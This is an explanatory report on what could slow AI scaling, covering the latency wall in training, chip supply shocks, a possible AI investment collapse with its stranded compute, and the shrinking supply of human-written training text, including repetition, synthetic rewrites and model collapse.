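A developer with unlimited chips would still need some minimum time to train a model, because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall:

minimum time = number of steps × shortest possible time per step

Within a training step, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer, then works back through the layers to calculate how to adjust its parameters. Each layer needs the previous layer's output, and the chips take time to exchange data. Adding chips lets the developer process more text at once but does not remove these delays.

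Larger batches reduce the number of steps because they give a more reliable estimate of how to change the parameters, so the model can learn more from each step. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good, so extra text adds little and doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps.

The minimum time therefore rises as runs get bigger. Under the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found, a run with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the tokens, which means ten times as many steps if the batch can't grow. A minimum of 27 days would become 270 days, which is about the longest a developer would want to train. Each step also takes longer if the larger model has more layers.

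In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP on the hardware of the time. That is about 6,000 to 200,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the largest runs would reach that limit between about 2031 and 2034.

Chip supply would probably limit training runs sooner than latency would. The same study estimated that manufacturers could provide enough chips for a run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. This range overlaps with the one for latency, so latency could limit training runs first if chip production grows unusually fast.

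Spending more on chips would not solve the latency problem, so latency is more of a ceiling than the shortages of memory or wafers are. Developers could raise this ceiling with faster connections between chips, different network layouts or training methods that work with larger batches. It applies only to a single training run, so a company that reached it could still use additional chips for experiments or to serve customers.

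### If supply stopped suddenly

Shortages and long lead times slow growth in the number of chips. A war or blockade that closed Taiwan's fabs could stop most of the supply within months. Logic dies leave the fab about 16 weeks, and are packaged about eight weeks, before the finished chip ships. If Taiwan stopped both making and packaging chips, most deliveries of new AI chips would stop in about two months, apart from what suppliers had in storage.

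Fabs outside Taiwan could replace only a small part of the lost production. TSMC's Arizona fabs would help, but some of their wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging. A 3-nanometre plant in Japan is due to start in 2028, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. Over the next several years TSMC is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so its expansion will not end the world's dependence on the island. Building new fabs after a halt would take years, even with unlimited money.

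An embargo on one country has a different effect, because the factories keep running and can sell to someone else. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. American chip designers were increasing their own orders at the time, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's HBM. The controls cut off China's access to the memory without reducing the world's capacity to make it. A government can lift an embargo much faster than anyone can replace a destroyed fab.

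Existing chips keep working in both cases. If the world's stock of AI compute had been doubling every year when production stopped, it would be half as large as expected after one year and an eighth as large after three. The stock would still be about the same size as on the day production stopped, minus any chips that had failed. Developers could still train new models on it, and better algorithms would keep adding to effective compute, though perhaps more slowly.

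A halt in Taiwan's chip production would slow AI far more than the shortages of 2026, and could give governments and safety researchers several extra years. It would do much less to reduce the dangers that existing models pose, because people could keep running them.

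## A collapse of investment and the computing power it would leave behind

Chip factories could also stop expanding because their customers run out of money. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend more than it earned until 2030, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper on how the US Congress should respond to a crash. Companies in that position can grow only if investors and lenders are willing to wait for a return.

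### Where the money comes from

The largest share of the money comes from the cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026).

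This has used up most of their spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running their businesses and paying for such investments, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

Companies therefore borrow more. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that keeps the debt off its balance sheet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. AI-related debt across all companies was growing by about $100 billion a quarter. Neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that buy AI chips and rent them out, depend heavily on loans. Some of these loans come from private credit funds, which invest the savings of pension and life insurance customers.

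Suppliers also finance their own customers. In a 2025 deal, Nvidia was to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy more Nvidia chips. Such deals let the customer order more than it could otherwise afford, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses both the sales and the investment.

Developers can also sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion this way in November 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

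Nobody knows how much revenue would justify this spending. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and think the industry needs revenue of $650 billion a year to make that worthwhile. The consultants Bain & Company think it needs $2 trillion a year. OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic's was $4 billion, though by March 2026 each was earning at a rate of about $19 billion a year.

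### How one stall could cause another

An investment collapse could start with a disappointing model. If developers run out of useful training text, or extra compute adds less capability, a new model may be only slightly better than the last. Customers then have little reason to pay more for it, and the developer misses its revenue forecast. Lenders who relied on that forecast refuse to finance the next data centre. Training compute stops growing, even though chips and electricity are available.

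Investment can collapse without a fall in revenue. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that traffic was only doubling each year. Several cable companies went bankrupt and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value, even though internet use kept growing.

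Shortages of power or equipment can also lead to a loss of funding, because a delayed data centre earns nothing while its owner pays interest. The neocloud Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with compute, and Anthropic may be able to cancel it without penalty if Nscale delivers late, according to Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. Morgan Stanley expects that, through 2028, US data centre developers will have about a third less electricity than they need to run the chips it expects manufacturers to sell. If buyers cannot power more chips, they will probably order fewer. Bryant also mentions the more hopeful view that shortages protect the boom by keeping companies from building more compute than customers want.

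Ramzanali describes two ways a crash could spread. In the milder one, which resembles the dot-com crash of 2000, most of the damage stays within the technology industry. Large companies halt construction and cut research, and many of the neoclouds and builders that depend on them fail. In the more severe one, which resembles 2008, losses on AI loans weaken banks, insurers and investment funds, which then lend less to everyone else. The largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so trouble at one could quickly reach the rest.

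Transformer considers a repeat of 2008 less likely, because many of the biggest potential losers have plenty of money. That argument was stronger in late 2025, before the four largest spenders used so much of their free cash flow.

### Compute growth without growing budgets

How much would compute growth slow if budgets stopped rising? Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked this out from the largest training systems of each period:

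| Year | Chips | Operations per second | Cost | Largest likely training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10^18 | – | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028, on trend | – | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |

The chips are successive generations from Nvidia. Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Better hardware contributed only about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets the rest. The cost of the largest system grew 2.35-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. At that pace it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thinks nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable by then.

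Six years of 3.55-fold growth multiplies compute by about 2,000. If budgets then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as hardware improved. The time needed for another 2,000-fold gain is:

years = ln 2,000 ÷ ln(yearly growth)

At 1.4-fold a year, that is about 22 years, so the gain made between 2022 and 2028 would not happen again until about 2050.

One objection from readers of the post was that Nvidia sells its chips for much more than they cost to make and might have to cut its prices in a slump. Nesov replied that this could save at most about 60% of the cost of a system, equivalent to 2.8 years of hardware progress. According to a later comment, Nvidia's profit margin is only about a quarter of a data centre's cost, so eliminating it would be worth less than a year of progress.

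Another reader estimated growth from chip production instead of budgets. If the chip area produced grew 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of area grew 1.2-fold, compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov got nearly the same figure by assuming budgets would grow 10% a year as AI spreads through the economy, and agreed that the second 2,000-fold gain might come by 2045.

A further comment suggested that the slowdown could be worse than Nesov calculated. Chip sales pay for the research that makes chips better, so if sales stop growing, hardware might improve by less than 1.4-fold a year.

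In 2025, Nesov assumed that the largest companies could afford to invest about $80 billion a year, but Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026. A company with that budget could pay for the $140 billion system. Spread over two years, the $770 billion system would cost $385 billion a year, less than twice Amazon's 2026 budget. However, these budgets have to cover all of a company's data centres, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to businesses other than its cloud. With so little free cash flow left, further growth will depend more on lenders and shareholders. The financial limit therefore remains, but it looks a year or two further away than it did in 2025.

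Budgets can also slow down without stopping. The four companies' combined spending grew about 1.7-fold a year from 2024 to 2026. If it reaches the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald thinks likely for 2027, it will have grown by less than 1.4-fold that year. Putting these rates into the formula, with hardware still improving 1.4-fold a year, gives a range between Nesov's two cases:

| Growth in budgets | Growth in compute | Time for a 2,000-fold gain |
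|---|---|---|
| Nesov's trend for 2022–2028 | 3.55-fold a year | 6 years |
| 1.7-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year | 9 years |
| 1.37-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 12 years |
| 1.1-fold a year | 1.55-fold a year | 17 years |
| None | 1.4-fold a year | 22 years |

In a real collapse, budgets would shrink. If they halved and stayed there, hardware would have to improve for two years before the largest new system could match the size of the largest one built before the collapse. If budgets fell by 80%, it would take almost five years.

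Construction was already behind Nesov's trend in 2026. According to a comment on the post, the trend implies a system of about 5 GW in 2028, more than twice what the largest site under construction should reach that year. Developers could make up some of the difference by linking several sites.

AI progress would respond more slowly than compute. One commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its previous rate. Meanwhile, the companies would get better at using the people and chips they already had.

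### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on October 6, 2026. At the end of the month, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in their worst trading day ever, even though Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon fell about 7%, while Microsoft rose 4%, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

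On November 5, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 4.4% and the Nasdaq ended more than 10% below its peak. The sell-off followed midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk 30% of the US data centre capacity expected in 2028 (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

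The slide continued on November 25, when the Nasdaq 100 lost more than 4%, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On December 4, Nvidia fell by nearly 8% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). A report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing also contributed to that day's fall.

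Demand for compute was still strong. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48%, and the company had more demand than it could meet. SK Hynix had recently reported its $62 billion quarterly profit. During the slide, Anthropic priced its IPO higher than it had first planned, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

However, high chip revenues are weak evidence against a coming collapse, because they come from the same spending by cloud companies and AI developers that investors doubt will pay off. The revenue developers earn from their own customers is a better guide, and OpenAI's was growing more slowly than it had planned.

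Falling share prices are also weak evidence that a collapse has begun, because they reflect expected profits. Even a fall like the Nasdaq's after the dot-com peak, when it lost 80% of its value and took 15 years to recover, doesn't take back money that companies have already raised. In late October 2026, the largest companies still planned to spend more in 2027, and Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, so some of its spending would continue even if it lost confidence. The damage was clearest among the neoclouds, which borrow the most. Cuts to the largest companies' spending plans for 2027 would be much stronger evidence.

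### What would happen to the chips

If a data centre's owner goes bankrupt, the chips still work. They become stranded compute, meaning machines that have lost their intended customers or financing. Lenders would probably sell them for much less than they cost. A market for used chips already exists, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that another opened in July.

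A buyer who gets the chips cheaply can rent them out cheaply too. Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster used about 1.7 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 15 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour according to one index of actual transactions, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. The transaction price could fall by about 80%, to 55 cents, and still leave 40 cents an hour after electricity for staff, repairs and profit.

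Until then, old chips had held their value well because new ones were scarce. H100 rental prices rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). A crash would remove much of that scarcity.

Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful vary widely. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that developers expect AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years. Google says its servers generally last six years. The investor Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of overstating how long their chips last to make their profits look better.

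Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives evidence for much longer chip lives. By its estimates, renting an A100 for five years costs 80% as much per hour as renting one for a month, even though the chip's design would be over eleven years old by the end of the contract. The figure is 60% for the H100 and 54% for the newer B200. Customers were renting 74% of available A100s in March 2026 and 90% in September. But Ornn sells data about this market, its long-term prices are analysts' estimates, and it collected them during a shortage.

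A crash would have opposing effects on a chip's useful life. Weak demand would reduce what an old chip could earn, but lower spending would delay the newer chips that make it obsolete. Chips would still wear out physically, and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argues that AI chips deteriorate quickly under typical workloads.

Older chips can still be useful for both training and running models. In three and a half months, 100,000 H100s could train a model with about 15 times the compute used for GPT-4. This would cost about $700 million at the October rent and about $140 million at 55 cents an hour. The A100 can be cheaper for running models than its successor, the H100. Ornn calculates that, at full use, producing a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose files anyone can download, costs 12 cents on an A100 and 27 cents on an H100.

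Greenstein doubts that AI data centres would suit many other purposes, because their chips are specialised and many sites are far from users. Distance would matter less to a buyer who still wanted to run AI. A reader of the Transformer article pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to start answering.

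### Who would continue the research

Cheap compute could soften the effect of a crash on AI developers. A company that lost half its compute budget while rents fell by three-quarters could rent twice as much compute as before. It would benefit only where it could renegotiate or leave contracts made at the old prices. Cloud companies would bear more of the loss, because they need years of rent to pay for their data centres, whereas a developer can cut its research spending quickly.

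Old chips would be especially useful for experiments, which use much more of developers' research compute than final training runs do. Researchers who no longer had to release a larger model every few months could test unusual designs, some of which might learn more from less compute or data. A crash could therefore slow the growth of training runs while speeding up the search for an alternative to scaling. But even with cheap chips, someone would have to pay the researchers. The opportunity would also be brief if Greenstein is right about how long AI data centres last. Fibre-optic cable was useful for decades after the telecom crash, so new companies had much longer to build on it.

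Kshirsagar thinks newcomers would gain little from what he calls "three-year-old chips at firesale prices", because established companies could still afford the latest hardware. This is a strong objection to the idea that small companies would overtake the leaders. It matters less for researchers looking for a better method, since they don't need the biggest cluster to test one.

Large profitable companies would be better placed to continue frontier development. Amazon, Google and Meta have negative free cash flow, but most of the shortfall comes from investments they could reduce. Before paying for such investments, the four largest spenders together were still generating more than half a trillion dollars a year in cash. Large companies could also buy unfinished data centres cheaply and hire researchers from failed competitors. Mark Zuckerberg could continue even if Meta's other shareholders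 objected, because he controls the company's votes.

These companies would still have to pay their debts and meet their purchase commitments, and a crash might reduce their advertising and cloud revenue. They would probably train larger models at a slower pace, closer to the lower rows of the table. Fewer companies would then control frontier AI, which would also affect safety funding and competition between countries.

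Governments could take over some of the compute instead. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and pay for research that companies stop funding. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies and wants any financial help to come with public benefits, such as a government stake in the company.

Electricity for the data centres would cost little compared with building them. But a public cloud would need its own rules about who could train powerful models on it, and Congress would have to act quickly, because many of the chips could be near the end of their useful lives if buying the sites took three years. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, and a later owner could install new chips without waiting years for a grid connection.

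## Running out of human-written training data

Money and chips are of limited use to a developer that has run out of text, because a larger model needs proportionally more text under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The larger model can represent more patterns, but it has to learn them from examples, and the patterns it has yet to learn are increasingly rare. In an example from a reader of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, once a model can handle things that come up once in a hundred billion tokens, further improvement depends on things that come up once in a trillion.

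If the number of training tokens D stays fixed, the scaling law predicts that loss cannot fall below E + B/D^b, however much compute the developer adds. With the constants used earlier, that floor is 0.077 above E at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.024 above E at 40 trillion, and 0.012 above E at 300 trillion.

The formula probably understates the problem for large models, because it implies that a shortage of data raises the loss equally at every model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on small fixed datasets and found that the penalty for scarce data grew with model size.

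### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) gives a widely used estimate of the stock of human text. The estimate starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion.

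| Source | Tokens, in trillions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, as text equivalents | 300 | – |
| Video, as text equivalents | 1,350 | – |

Much web text is useless for training. In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming the model. Training on the good text repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it, which roughly makes up for the text discarded. After both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

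The largest training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. From this, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use the whole stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, in a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The date would be a year earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text.

Later figures haven't changed this picture much. Nesov cites an estimate that the pages Common Crawl had collected before 2023 contain 240 trillion tokens, which is near the top of the range in the table. Of the model families released in 2025, Qwen 3 used up to 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 up to 40 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of only 3% a year for web text, while the compute for training on it grows fourfold.

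Social media and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens of private text, but the quality is low, using it would violate people's privacy, and rival companies own different parts of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all of it together would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The four largest technology companies planned to spend more than that on buildings and equipment in 2026, but few investors would pay that much for text of uncertain quality.

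### What a 2026 training run would need

Nesov projected in 2025 that the largest training systems of 2026 could support a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Since compute is six times parameters times tokens, the number of tokens depends only on the FLOP and the best ratio of tokens to parameters:

tokens = √(ratio × FLOP ÷ 6)

Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta later measured 40 for Llama 3.1 405B, using a different dataset and more compute. Both ratios are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The compute depends on the active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token. A model with 1:32 sparsity activates about one parameter in 32.

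Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 showing that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times higher than for a dense model at 1:8 sparsity, and six times higher at 1:32. A likely reason is that the inactive parameters reduce the size penalty at almost no cost in compute. The data penalty is then the larger of the two, so the developer gains more from extra text than from extra active parameters. Starting from Meta's ratio of 40, this gives:

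| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10^27 FLOP (2026) | Tokens for 5 × 10^28 FLOP (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Hoffmann's ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Meta's ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 1:8 sparsity | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 1:32 sparsity | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Even the lowest 2026 figure is almost three times the 40 trillion tokens that Llama 4 used, and the highest is ten times as much. A developer can train on less text than is ideal, but then some of the compute improves the model less.

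### Training on the same text again

The simplest remedy is to use each text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters. One went through 178 billion tokens once, and the other went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. A formula fitted to many such runs gives the amount of fresh text that repeated text can replace:

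effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of passes after the first. Training for four passes over the same text is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

In practice, too many passes make a model overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise its training texts and predicts new text less well. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the scaling law. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. They tested the new law by training the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The original scaling law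 recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, the formula above recommended 950 million and seven, and the new law recommended 2.2 billion and three. The new law's model made the best predictions and the original law's model the worst.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it had 300. With 500 million unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, extra compute increased the predicted loss, whether it went to a larger model, more passes or both.

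Training the sparsest model in the table on 400 trillion tokens would mean ten passes through 40 trillion. If Chai and Xiong's result held at that scale, the 360 trillion repeated tokens would be worth about 180 trillion fresh ones, making the whole run worth about 220 trillion. The 2028 run would need 35 passes, well into the range where repetition does harm.

Extrapolating this far is risky because the largest model behind that result had 361 million parameters. One reader of Nesov's post suspected that huge datasets can usefully be repeated fewer times because they already contain the same ideas in many wordings. On the other hand, developers can repeat text more carefully than by going through everything ten times. Chai and Xiong found that spreading the repeats out works much better than replaying one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next.

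### Filtering, code and other media

Filtering can help even when text is scarce. In an experiment Nesov describes, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that filtering helps mainly on noisy datasets, so developers with clean datasets have less to gain from it. It also found that adding Python code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language. Developers already train on a lot of code, so they have probably gained most of this benefit.

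Adding images and video to the indexed web's text would roughly quadruple the stock of training data if each of their tokens were as useful as a text token. They seem unlikely to be that useful for learning language and reasoning. Another reader of Nesov's post, citing an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, pointed out that a video frame contains far more detail than a word and is much harder to predict. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on an even mix of some kinds of data makes each kind more useful, and they mention that genomics has enormous amounts of data. But nobody knows how much a model would learn about law or engineering from DNA sequences.

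### Rewritten and synthetic text

A language model can also turn existing documents into new ones, such as by rewriting a web page as an encyclopaedia article or a tutorial. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite every document up to 32 times. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the originals and the rewrites performed as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised this to 1.64 times. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times.

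The Llama model had already learned from trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have ended up in the rewrites. A frontier developer has no stronger model to use in this way. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely removed this advantage. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten, and had it rewrite its own training data. They then trained a new model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained only on repeated originals. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew eightfold.

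Rewrites helped the largest model at every budget in mathematics and code, but in question answering the originals alone were better until the budget exceeded six passes' worth of compute. Rewriting also takes compute. Roberts and colleagues estimate that producing a token takes about two-thirds as much compute as training a model of the same size on it.

These results may not hold for much larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the value of repeated and paraphrased tokens levels off as more are added and falls as models grow. According to Roberts and colleagues, the paper projects that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter model still clearly benefited from rewrites, but an outside model wrote them and fresh text was plentiful. Their result therefore shows that large models can learn from rewrites,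 but not that a frontier developer can use them to replace missing text.

Fully synthetic text seems more limited. Roberts and colleagues cite a study of more than a thousand models in which the best training mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text. Training on rephrased text alone worked less well than training on natural text. In another study they cite, the benefit of synthetic mathematics levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of a frontier dataset.

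### Model collapse

AI companies could easily produce enough text to train on. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained on such text could gradually drift away from the patterns in human writing, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace model collapse to errors that build up when each model learns from the output of the one before. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern, and the training procedure adds further errors. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. If one document in a million mentions some fact, and each generation of training data contains a million documents, there is about a 37% chance that the next generation never mentions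 it. Once the fact has disappeared, later models cannot learn it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first, and eventually the output can lose nearly all its variety.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on a collection of articles, having it write a replacement dataset of the same size, training the next model on that, and so on. Later models made more errors and produced some text that the first model would never have written. When each new model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

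In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each generation of models only on new data with training it on new and old data together. Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters got steadily worse when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but stayed equally good or improved when it was added to that data. Having more data does not alone explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

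They also proved it for a simple statistical model. If each generation of data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each round's output is a smaller share of the training data, and the added errors shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first error. Keeping the original data also means that every round of training includes the rare cases.

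Accumulation does not always work as well. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with images of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites studies that found that collapse persists in mixed data, or that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) warns that adding too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

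Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows forever. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. A developer that has run out of natural data doesn't have that option, so synthetic text only needs to work better than further repeating the data it already has.

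Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of model collapse depend on developers deleting their real data after each generation of models, which they have no reason to do. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that a minimum share of real data has been proven to keep training stable in some settings. Model collapse is therefore unlikely to ruin future models, but they could still lose rare knowledge, which limits how far synthetic text can stretch a fixed supply of human writing.

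### Learning more from the same text

Standard training methods date from when text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues looked for the best model they could train on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training and makes memorisation harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss approached a floor of 3.43. They then trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to pick up different features of the text, so together they do better than one large model.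 Averaging three models was enough to beat the 3.43 floor, and choosing settings to suit averaging lowered the limit to 3.27. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the limit from using both larger models and more of them.

Running many models for every user would be expensive, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate eight of them, and it kept 83% of the improvement. They also tried the approach on specialised mathematical text, where averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion.

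Another method is to hide random words in the training text, which forces the model to rely less on exact memory. Xu and colleagues estimate that adding this to strong weight decay helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a benchmark for such methods, slowrun, which fixes the data at 100 million tokens and leaves compute almost unlimited.

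A dataset of 100 million tokens is realistic for Basque or Slovenian, but Llama 4's is 400,000 times larger. Kim and colleagues predict from fitted curves that the improvement persists with more data. However, 5.17 is the limit with unlimited compute, so a real developer would get less.

### How far the wall has moved

If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, the number of tokens a balanced run needs grows about 2.05-fold, the square root of that. Any change in the usable supply or in the amount needed can therefore be converted into years:

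| Change | Effect | Shift in the data wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1:32 sparsity instead of Hoffmann's ratio | 3.5 times the tokens needed | 1.7 years earlier |
| Best result from rewriting | 1.8 times the data | 0.8 years later |
| Weight decay and averaged models | 5.2 times the data | 2.3 years later |
| Images and video, if as useful as text | 4.2 times the data | 2 years later |

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate of 2028 for when text runs out already accounts for repeating text in training. If the gains found in experiments multiplied together and carried over fully to frontier models, rewriting text and training better would delay that date by about three years, and using sparse models would bring it forward by almost two. Text would then run out around 2029 or 2030, or a couple of years later if video turns out to be very useful. If the gains shrink at larger scales, sparse models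 could already be short of text. In either case the limit is gradual, because each further token of rewritten or repeated text improves a model a little less.

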